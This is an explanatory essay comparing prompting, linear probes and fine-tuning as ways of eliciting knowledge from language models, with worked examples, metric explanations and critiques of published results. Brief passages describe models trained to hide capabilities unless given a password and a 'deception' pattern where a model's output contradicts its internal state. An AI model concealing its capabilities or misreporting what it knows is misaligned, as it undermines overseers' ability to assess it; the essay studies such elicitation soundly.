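# Fine-tuning as a baseline for eliciting knowledge from language models

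## How prompting, probing and fine-tuning each get an answer from a model

Eliciting knowledge from a language model means drawing out information the model already has, rather than teaching it something new. Language models learn many facts from their training text, but their answers do not always reflect those facts. A model may get a question wrong in one phrasing and right in another. It may also output a wrong answer while its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) contain enough information to identify the right one. Better elicitation would make models more reliable, and it also matters for safety. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) starts from the point that developers cannot judge how safe a model is without assessing its dangerous capabilities, including any that ordinary questions fail to bring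 out.

Researchers can get an answer from a model in three main ways. They can ask it (prompting), train a small classifier on its activations (probing), or train the model itself a little further on examples of the task and then ask (fine-tuning). Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that earlier studies had found probes slightly more reliable than plain questions. But probes are trained on labelled answers, which plain questions don't use. Fine-tuning can use the same labels without special machinery, so it is the obvious baseline, the simple method that a more sophisticated one should beat.

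Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The language model in their example assigns a high probability to "yes", presumably because Sting, a musician, used to sing in a band called The Police. The rest of this explanation applies all three methods to this question, using illustrative probabilities rather than measured ones.

### Asking the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector of activations at every layer, also known as a hidden state. The vector $h$ at the last token of the last layer then determines what comes next. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, write the step as

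$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h)$$

where the matrix $W$ turns $h$ into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Querying means asking an unmodified model a question and reading its output or these probabilities. Suppose that after the Sting question the model gives 0.12 to "yes" and 0.04 to "no". The other 0.84 goes to tokens such as "Sting", "The" or a line break. To get a yes/no answer, the researcher discards the 0.84 and renormalises, which gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". Liu and colleagues do this with the strings "true" and "false" on two of their three datasets. The step is harmless when most of the probability is on the two answers. When very little is, as here, the 75% describes a choice between two answers that the model would rarely have given.

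The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score low merely for being long. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore also try a score normalised for length. Their third method asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. All three methods use only the model's outputs, and they can rank the same answers differently. The wording of the prompt also matters. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought that better ones probably exist.

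A few-shot prompt is a query preceded by a few solved examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use eight or ten, depending on the dataset. For the question about Sting, the prompt would contain ten other yes/no questions with their correct answers, followed by the real one. The model's weights don't change, but the prompt does supply labels.

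A trained prefix falls between prompting and the trained methods. Li and colleagues found that written instructions worked poorly on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so they trained a prefix of up to 200 "virtual tokens", which are vectors that are placed before the text and don't correspond to actual words. They describe this as prompting, and the model's own weights stay fixed. But the prefix is learned from labelled data, so it belongs with the trained methods when comparing which methods use labels.

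### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the activations of a frozen model. Liu and colleagues run the model on the question together with a candidate answer and take the final hidden state of the last layer. For Sting this takes two runs, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no", and gives two vectors. The probe scores each of them:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

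Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a single constant. If $w \cdot h + b$ comes to −1.4 for the "yes" vector and 0.4 for the "no" vector, the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns these into 0.20 and 0.60. Normalising over the two answers gives 25% and 75%, so the probe's answer is "no". (In the published example too, the probe favours "no".)

The values of $w$ and $b$ come from logistic regression on question–answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect. Other design choices vary a good deal. Gekhman and colleagues train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on a separate development set. They also train mostly on questions the model already answers correctly, because they reason that a probe can learn to detect correctness only where the activations contain it. Hase and colleagues join the vectors from the middle and last layers of Llama-2-70b, Meta's 70-billion-parameter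 model, which gives the probe 16,384 inputs. They fit the probe on 160 questions. Because it has far more weights than examples, a penalty on large weights is needed to keep the fit stable.

With any probe, the classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Li and colleagues point out that a probe could in principle learn a task on top of random representations. Researchers guard against this by running the same probe on a copy of the model with randomly reset weights, or by giving it a control task with arbitrary labels. Liu and colleagues add that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found.

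### Training the model and asking again

Fine-tuning continues the training of some or all of the model's own weights on examples of the task. Given pairs of a question $x$ and a correct answer $y$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer. A yes/no answer has one token, so each question contributes one term. If the right answer is "no" and the model gives it 0.25, that term is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. At 0.90 it would be 0.11. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that bring the total down.

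The researcher leaves the Sting question out of the training set, then puts it to the fine-tuned model and reads off the probabilities as before. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, after training it on true question–answer pairs. Part of what such training does is teach the model the expected format, which will move most of the 0.84 probability that went to irrelevant tokens to "yes" and "no". Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, treat this early format learning as distinct from gaining a capability.

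Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. The common substitute is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer which used to compute $W_0 x$ now computes

$$W_0 x + B A x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues trained as few as 4.7 million parameters on GPT-3, which has 175 billion. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting $BA$ at the end restores it.

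LoRA trains few parameters, but Hu and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on the three GPT-3 tasks they tried. The training can also be short. Hase and colleagues use 160 examples and generally make about 12 weight updates, using rank-16 QLoRA, a variant that keeps the frozen model at reduced numerical precision.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled examples | Access to the model | Parameters trained | What produces the answer |
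|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | None | Output text or probabilities | None | The original model |
| Few-shot prompt | A handful (8 or 10 in Hase and colleagues) | Output text or probabilities | None | The original model, given a longer input |
| Linear probe | Often hundreds or thousands of questions (160 in Hase and colleagues, about 2,000 in Gekhman and colleagues) | Internal activations | One per activation entry, usually plus one | The original model plus a classifier |
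| LoRA | Can be the same set as the probe's | Weights | 2 × width × rank for each square matrix adapted | A changed model; the original is recoverable |
| Full fine-tuning | Can be the same set as the probe's | Weights | All of them | A changed model |

The choice of method often depends first on access to the model. Developers of most leading commercial models do not release the weights, so outside researchers can query those models but can rarely probe them.

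The arguments start with the last column. A right answer to a query comes from the original model, but when a fine-tuned model answers correctly, training may have either brought out knowledge the model already had or added it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is the simplest score. Two others appear often in this literature because they also use the numbers behind each answer.

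AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, making eight correct–wrong pairs. The model gave "BMW" a score of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, "BMW Group" 0.001 and the rest almost nothing. "Volvo" outranks three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so the AUROC is 3/8, or 0.375, which is worse than guessing.

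Gekhman and colleagues compute this share within each question and then average. An ordinary AUROC pools the answers to all questions, so it also compares a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. A score that only tracks question difficulty can therefore do well on the pooled version, but it gets no credit on the per-question version.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and 70 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would make it poorly calibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged. A method can also be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of only 0.5, if it outputs 50%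 for every statement in a set where half are true.

### Three meanings of "the model knows it"

In the plainest sense, a model knows a fact if it outputs the right answer when asked. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces one version of this definition to Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But models complete paraphrases of the same sentence inconsistently. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore use a stricter test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They ask four questions about each fact, two in each direction (from subject to object and back), and require the model to answer every one correctly more than half the time. They also define a weaker state, "encoded", for a fact the model can reproduce when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. The number of facts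 a model is counted as knowing depends heavily on the definition. Leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested but fail to recall 25–33% of them unless they can reason before answering.

In a second sense, a model knows a fact if a probe can decode it from the activations. The model in the Sting example fails the first test but passes this one. Gemma does the same on the Volvo B58. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. This is one hand-picked case, and its significance is open to dispute. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model knowing something from people learning it by using the model, which requires only that the information be somewhere in the internal states. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt would have elicited some apparently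 hidden knowledge. They also consider it an open question how reliably methods based on internal states capture what a model encodes.

The third meaning is that the model will output the answer after light training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used fine-tuning this way, training models to answer questions without reference text to measure what their parameters stored. Greenblatt tested the idea on models trained to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the capabilities without it. The weakness of this definition is that it depends on how much training counts as light, since enough training will teach a model almost anything. Testing the model before training can't show whether the capability was already there, because, as Donoway and colleagues observe,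 a latent capability and an absent one can have identical zero-shot performance (performance with no examples and no training).

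## Why probes and queries must be compared on the same labels

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions in a dataset correctly when asked, while a probe trained on its activations gets 75% right. Stephen Casper used these illustrative figures in a talk on the paper by Liu and colleagues, which he co-wrote. He pointed out that this compares a many-shot method with a zero-shot one. Only the probe has been trained on labelled answers, so its lead may come entirely from those labels. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model contains the right answer to about 5% of the questions but outputs a wrong one.

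Newer studies often have the same imbalance. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, compared probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o with plain questions to the same model. One task was to judge whether GPT-4o's answers to factual questions were correct. The probe could train on about 8,000 labelled question–answer pairs, 80% of the 10,000 in the dataset. They concluded that zero-shot questioning is a reasonable baseline and that probes can substantially outperform it given enough training data. This result is useful to anyone who has the labels and needs a monitor, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have judged the answers after training on the same 8,000 examples.

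The number of labels doesn't have to be large. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained linear models on the hidden states of open-source language models to estimate figures such as county unemployment rates and companies' total assets. A few dozen labelled examples were enough for these estimates to beat the models' own text answers. Gekhman and colleagues, who report an average 40% gap between internal and expressed knowledge, likewise used their training and development questions only for the probe.

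### What labels change

A query and a linear probe are more alike than they look. Let $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ be the rows of the output matrix $W$ that give the scores for "yes" and "no". If the researcher discards every other token and renormalises, the query's probability for "yes" is

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{w_{\text{yes}} \cdot h}}{e^{w_{\text{yes}} \cdot h} + e^{w_{\text{no}} \cdot h}} = \sigma\big((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h\big)$$

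This has the same form as the probe's $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. The query is a linear classifier whose weights come from the model's original training and whose constant $b$ is zero. Labels let the probe choose better weights and a better constant. (Liu and colleagues apply their probe after a candidate answer rather than just before one, so their two methods don't use the same $h$, but only the probe has weights fitted to the task.)

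The constant alone can make a large difference. Suppose $(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$ is 3.0 and 2.5 for two true statements, and 1.0 and 0.5 for two false ones. The ranking is perfect, but all four values are above zero, so the model answers "yes" every time and scores 50%. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 raises the score to 100% without changing what the model has computed.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found nearly this situation in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They gave it 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one edit that made them wrong. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200, for an accuracy of 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, got 89.8% right.

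Those two numbers probably overstate how much the model knows but doesn't report. The difference between its own scores for "YES" and "NO" already ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.887 against the probe's 0.964. Fitting a single threshold to that difference raised accuracy to 81.0%, which closed almost four-fifths of the gap. Setting the threshold at the median worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%, and Villuri and colleagues show that the examples also worked mostly by moving the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering gave 90.2% without any labels.

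A probe can also learn shortcuts from its labels. When Villuri and colleagues showed the model only the conclusion, without the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. It can't have been detecting whether the conclusion followed from the premises, because the model wasn't given them. Some of the edited sentences were less plausible, and the probe learned to detect this from the labels.

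### How probes and queries disagree

Liu and colleagues examined why probes outperformed queries in two older models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used three datasets. BoolQ contains yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions. CREAK contains true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote about people, things and ideas, such as the claim that Harry Potter could teach broomstick flying.

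Liu and colleagues' probes were generally more accurate than their zero-shot queries, as in earlier work. But overall accuracy doesn't show how often the two methods disagree. A probe that leads by 5 points could be right on 5% of questions where the query is wrong and never the reverse. It could also be right on 15% where the query is wrong, and wrong on 10% where the query is right. Only the first pattern suggests that the probe has uncovered a store of answers in the model. So Liu and colleagues compared the methods question by question, plotting the query's probability for the right answer against the probe's.

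They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- *Confabulation*: one of the methods is uncertain. In model confabulation, for example, the query gives something close to a coin toss while the probe is confident.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the query do well on different subsets of the questions.
- *"Deception"*: the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. Casper puts the word in quotation marks, because the pattern alone doesn't establish any intent.

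If models were concealing answers that probes found, a large share of the disagreements between probes and queries should be "deception". Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for much more of them. The plots also tended to be symmetrical about the diagonal, so cases where only the probe was right were roughly matched by cases where only the query was right. Hidden knowledge doesn't explain the second group, but two imperfect classifiers that make different mistakes would produce both.

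Whether the Sting example counts as "deception" depends on how confident the query and the probe were. The query gave the wrong answer a probability of 75%, and the probe gave the right answer 75%. If "confident" means at least 90%, neither method was confident and the case isn't "deception", even though the answers alone would suggest that the model's output contradicts its internal state.

Liu and colleagues traced much of the probes' advantage over zero-shot queries to better calibration. The probes were often more accurate because they handled uncertain questions better, not because they were confidently right more often. We would expect this from training on labels, because logistic regression fits the probe's probabilities to the correct answers in the training set, while the query has had no such adjustment. A small correction may lower the query's probability of "yes" from 55% to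 45%, which changes its answer to "no".

A thesis by the paper's first author, *Truthfulness in Large Language Models* (Liu, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It found that a linear probe on the last layer improved accuracy by reducing the model's confidence in wrong answers, but was less effective at steering the model's behaviour towards right answers.

Because probes and queries partly fail on different questions, combining them can help. Liu and colleagues did this with an adjustable balance between the two, which amounts to

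$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. In some cases the combination was more accurate than either method alone. Casper therefore recommended combining the two for anyone who wants to build the best possible lie detector. The gain would be hard to explain if the probe could already read everything the model knew, since the query would then have nothing to add.

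### The fine-tuning check

The calibration result suggested testing the query with labels as well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs from each dataset and then queried it again. The probe was still 1.7% better on BoolQ, but the fine-tuned query was 6.9% better on SciQ and 4.0% better on CREAK.

If these differences are percentage points, adding them to the probe's scores or subtracting them gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned model:

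| GPT2-XL, % correct | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned query (implied) | 61.2 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| Lead | Probe, 1.7 | Fine-tuning, 6.9 | Fine-tuning, 4.0 |

This reverses the usual ranking on two of the three datasets. Probes on GPT2-XL are more accurate than the untrained query, but on SciQ and CREAK they are less accurate than the query after fine-tuning on labels. Someone with a labelled set of science questions who wanted the most accurate answers from GPT2-XL would therefore have done better to fine-tune it than to train a probe.

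The case for hidden knowledge also loses its main support. It rested on the idea that the activations contained answers that the outputs failed to express. But a modest amount of training led the outputs to give more right answers than the linear probe could find, so the probe's original lead can't show that the outputs were unable to express them. Casper's conclusion was that researchers should be careful not to favour a method merely because it looks inside the model. (He also mentioned unpublished experiments in which a consistency objective replaced the labels, with the same winner.)

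Fine-tuning may have taught GPT2-XL the extra answers, so the fine-tuned score may overstate what the original model knew. This doesn't restore the probe's lead, though, because the probe learned from labels too.

### How strong is the evidence?

The BoolQ result is the weakest of the three. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that always answering "yes" scores 62.17% on the development set and 62.31% on the test set. The probe's 62.9% is less than a percentage point above this, or roughly 20 questions out of 3,200, and the fine-tuned model's 61.2% is below it. Neither method had visibly learned to answer the questions, so the probe's higher score is little evidence that it works better.

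Models like GPT2-XL can learn BoolQ. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the original OpenAI GPT, a much smaller predecessor of GPT2-XL, on the BoolQ training set and got 72.9% on the development set. They got 69.6% with a recurrent network that had no language-model training and started only with pre-trained word vectors. The set-ups weren't identical, and Clark and colleagues say that they had to tune the optimisation settings to get the best results. Still, a fine-tuned GPT2-XL that scores below 62% was probably poorly trained. This matters for any study that uses fine-tuning as a baseline, because a poorly trained baseline is easy to beat.

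*CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a better test because its data are balanced, so always giving the more common answer scores only 51.6%. It also uses different entities for training and testing, so a method can't do well by memorising training claims about the same people or things. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the roughly 10,000 training claims, without a language model, and it scored 60.3% on the test set. The GPT2-XL probe scored 63.5%, only about 3 points higher, so labels and word counts together could account for most of its lead over guessing. The fine-tuned model scored about 7 points higher than the word-frequency classifier.

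That 7-point difference may understate what fine-tuning can do. Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned two RoBERTa models on the same training set. RoBERTa Base (125 million parameters) got 71.6%, and RoBERTa Large (355 million) got 80.3%. These models process text in both directions, which may suit the task better, so the comparison with GPT2-XL is loose. Still, these results give no reason to think that 67.5% was the most fine-tuning could achieve with those labels.

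Sampling error is another limitation. If the scores come from the standard test sets, BoolQ has about 3,200 questions, CREAK 1,371 and SciQ 1,000, the last figure being from *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017). Treating the two methods' errors as independent, a difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points on BoolQ, 3.6 on CREAK and 3.3 on SciQ. The probe's 1.7 points on BoolQ are within the margin. Fine-tuning's 4.0 on CREAK are just outside it, and its 6.9 on SciQ are well outside. (A question-by-question comparison would usually give narrower margins, but repeating the training with different random seeds would add some variation.)

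"4.0% better" could mean a relative improvement instead of percentage points. The fine-tuned model's scores would then be about 61.8, 84.2 and 66.0. The winners would be the same, but the lead on CREAK would shrink to 2.5 points, within the margin of error. SciQ is the only dataset on which fine-tuning clearly wins on either reading.

The labels also differed slightly. The probe was trained on both correct and incorrect question–answer pairs, while GPT2-XL was fine-tuned only on the correct ones. This should matter little for yes/no questions, since "Is Sting a police officer? No" already implies that "Yes" is wrong. It could matter more on SciQ, where the wrong options gave the probe extra information. Fine-tuning's better result on SciQ is more impressive because it didn't have that information.

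Liu and colleagues also ran the check on only one model, GPT2-XL from 2019, with one prompt template per experiment. A better template might have improved the zero-shot query, the fine-tuned query or both. They didn't run the check on GPT-J, so they didn't confirm the result even on a second model from the same period. I think the check is good evidence that a probe's lead over a zero-shot query proves little, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning generally beats probing.

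### The rule for a matched comparison

A comparison is matched when the methods use the same base model, labelled examples and test set. The labelled examples include any that researchers use to choose a layer, a threshold, a prompt or a stopping point, since those choices also depend on the labels. The methods don't have to train the same number of parameters. A probe on GPT2-XL has about 1,600 weights and full fine-tuning changes 1.5 billion, but that is part of the difference between the methods.

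A method wins a matched comparison if its lead is larger than sampling error and its score is clearly above the score from always giving the most common answer. Otherwise, the comparison is a draw. In the check on GPT2-XL, fine-tuning wins on SciQ, probably wins on CREAK and draws on BoolQ. The SciQ result is slightly less certain because the two methods used the labels differently.

A zero-shot query can't be fairly matched against a trained probe, but it is still worth reporting because it shows what users will get from the unmodified model. A query with a fitted threshold is a useful intermediate between the two. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, compares probes only with calibrated outputs, on the grounds that a gap calibration can close isn't evidence of a deeper failure.

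A classifier that uses only the text, trained on the same labels, is also a useful control. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers were correct only 2.4 points better than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, a difference within the variation between test folds. *Structured but Silent* (2026), by contrast, used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On requests with misleading wording, the probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 points, depending on the category. This is reasonable evidence that the activations contained more than surface cues. But the study queried the model with only four solved examples, so the model's outputs might have done as well as the probes with the full training set.

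### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the fine-tuning check on language models from 2025 or 2026, though several studies come close. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) trained probes and fine-tuned models on the same data splits, but it took the probes' activations from models already fine-tuned with LoRA, so the probes benefited from the fine-tuning they were supposed to be compared with. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that vision-language models made visual comparisons less well than their internal features could support, and that fine-tuning them directly on a task improved those comparisons. This suggests that training can close such gaps in newer systems, although the task was matching images, not recalling facts.

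The gap may also be smaller in newer models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgements about each case, in settings ranging from kidney-disease screening to the party game Werewolf. In the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of these responses well, and the probabilities that the models stated were fairly good measures of it. These results concern consistency rather than accuracy, but they suggest that a plain question is a better baseline with a strong current model than with GPT2-XL, whose probabilities for "true" and "false" may have had little to do with anything it would have written.

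The results from Villuri and colleagues fit this pattern. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the plain query was already 93.2% accurate and the probe 95.0%. The probe's advantage in AUROC over the model's own output scores fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. When answering freely, the 8-billion model was less accurate than the 4-billion one, at 84.8%, largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Applying a fitted threshold to its output scores to choose between the two answers raised its accuracy to 94.2%.

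The small remaining advantage is statistically detectable, but nobody has tested it against fine-tuning. Villuri and colleagues trained their probes on 29 of 30 logical structures at a time and tested them on the one left out. For a matched comparison, one could fine-tune the same Qwen3 models with LoRA on the same 29 structures and test them on the held-out structure. These models are six years newer than GPT2-XL.

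## Whether fine-tuning recalls facts or teaches them

The main objection to fine-tuning as a baseline is that it may outperform other methods by adding knowledge. It can improve even a model with no hidden knowledge, so a gain doesn't show that the model had any.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of getting RoBERTa Large to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A hand-written prompt got 85.2% right, a linear probe 88.8% and an automatically tuned prompt 91.4%. The published score for a fine-tuned RoBERTa was 96.7%. The extra five points could be skill from pre-training that the prompt failed to bring out, or skill that RoBERTa learned from the labelled reviews during fine-tuning.

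Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, show that learning some facts can help a model predict others in a popular test of factual recall. Facts should otherwise be easier to study than skills, because knowing one fact usually doesn't help with another. In the paper's example, learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about John Donne's birthplace.

### Filling in the blanks

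The test is LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. Each LAMA fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A hand-written template for each relation turns the fact into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model gets credit if it assigns the highest probability to the right word. Later studies mostly use the part of LAMA that comes from Wikidata, a public database. This part has 34,039 facts across 41 relations. BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter Google model from 2018 that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, gets 31.1% of them right.

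Petroni and colleagues treated such scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because better wording might bring out more, and it often does. In *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), Liu, Zheng and colleagues prompted BERT with "X is located in which country? ___" and got 31.4% right answers. Inserting "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested each fact with many different prompts and likewise found that models hold more facts than the best single template reveals.

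AutoPrompt automates the search for wording. It places five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacements for one trigger would most increase the probability of the right answers in a batch of training facts. It then tries those candidates on a second batch and keeps the best. The results are rarely good English. One prompt for the kind of music someone plays, filled in with the musician Hall Overton, was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___".

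Shin and colleagues ran the AutoPrompt search on up to 1,000 facts per relation, none in the test set. BERT's score rose from 31.1% to 43.3%, and they concluded that the model contained more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. That conclusion looks safe, since AutoPrompt doesn't change the model's weights.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In 2021, two studies compared tuned prompts with fine-tuning on LAMA and came to opposite conclusions.

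Liu, Zheng and colleagues introduced P-tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and replaces AutoPrompt's trigger words with trained vectors, much like the prefixes Li and colleagues trained for GPT-2. They compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning. In one, the model was given only the subject and trained to produce the object. In the other, it was also given LAMA's hand-written sentence. The test used about 29,000 LAMA facts whose answers are single tokens for both BERT and GPT-2.

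| % correct | Hand-written prompt, no training | Fine-tuning, subject only | Fine-tuning, hand-written prompt | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 31.7 | 51.6 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| BERT-large | 33.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 22.1 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 20.3 | 41.9 | 38.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.8 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 54.4 |

"GPT Understands, Too" found that P-tuning performed as well as fine-tuning or better, and suggested that fine-tuning may overwrite stored facts while P-tuning leaves them intact. P-tuning raised the score of the 11-billion-parameter MegatronLM, which was too large for the researchers to fine-tune, from 23.1% to 64.2%.

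Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-base on AutoPrompt's training facts, phrased using LAMA's hand-written sentences. Three passes through the data took about 45 minutes on one graphics card. The fine-tuned model scored 48.4% on the full set of 34,039 facts. The best prompting method in their comparison, AutoPrompt, scored 43.3%, followed by 38.3% for a method that trains a second BERT to rewrite the prompt and 34.1% for prompts mined from Wikipedia. They concluded that simple fine-tuning beats complicated prompt tuning.

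Both studies collected their training facts the way AutoPrompt did, so the facts don't explain the conflict. Most of the conflict disappears when the comparison includes P-tuning, which Fichtel and colleagues didn't test. On the same 34,039 facts, Liu, Zheng and colleagues report 48.3% for BERT-base with P-tuning, close to Fichtel's 48.4% with fine-tuning. For BERT-large, the figures are 50.6% with P-tuning and 51.6% with fine-tuning. The two methods are about equally good on these models, and AutoPrompt is worse than both.

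That leaves GPT-2, where P-tuning beat the better kind of fine-tuning by 4.6 points on the medium model and 7.9 on the XL. The input format may be part of the reason. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, and in the subject-only format those words don't include the relation, so the model has to infer what to answer from the training examples. But adding the hand-written sentence improved GPT-2 XL by only 1.6 points and made GPT-2 medium 3.7 points worse. This inconsistency suggests that some fine-tuning runs went badly. Updating all 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL on so few facts is easy to get wrong, and LoRA, which came out the same year, might have done better. The fine-tuning baseline may have been weak here, as it was on BoolQ.

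Neither study shows where the additional answers came from. BERT-base gained 17 to 21 points with either method, and both methods used tens of thousands of labelled facts as training data.

### Testing on held-out facts

All of these studies tested on held-out facts, so the models can't have memorised the test answers during training. But the facts in LAMA aren't independent, so this doesn't settle whether fine-tuning recalls facts or teaches them.

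Zhong and colleagues showed how much a method can learn from the training facts without a language model. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation scores 17.3% on LAMA. The right answer is Antarctica for 72% of the questions about continents and French for 60% of those about native languages. A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. It scores 62.0% on questions about manufacturers, for example by learning that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

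Tuned prompts exploit the same patterns. Shin and colleagues barred AutoPrompt from putting proper nouns or training answers into its prompts. For the relation "position held", it still found a string of words beginning "explorers voting municipal" that makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Adding one ordinary word can also make "bishop" a much more frequent answer. BERT gives it 9.5% of the time after "X has the position of", but 50.9% after "X has the position of a". The correct answer is "bishop" in 27.3% of cases. The second prompt came from a method that uses training facts to choose between candidate wordings.

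A prompt can carry information from the labels researchers used to choose it, even when it contains none of the answers and the model's weights never change. We therefore can't treat AutoPrompt's 43.3% as a lower bound on what BERT knew.

### Giving the training examples random labels

Researchers who train probes met this problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as

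$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random-label task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network could have memorised most of what it appeared to read from ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

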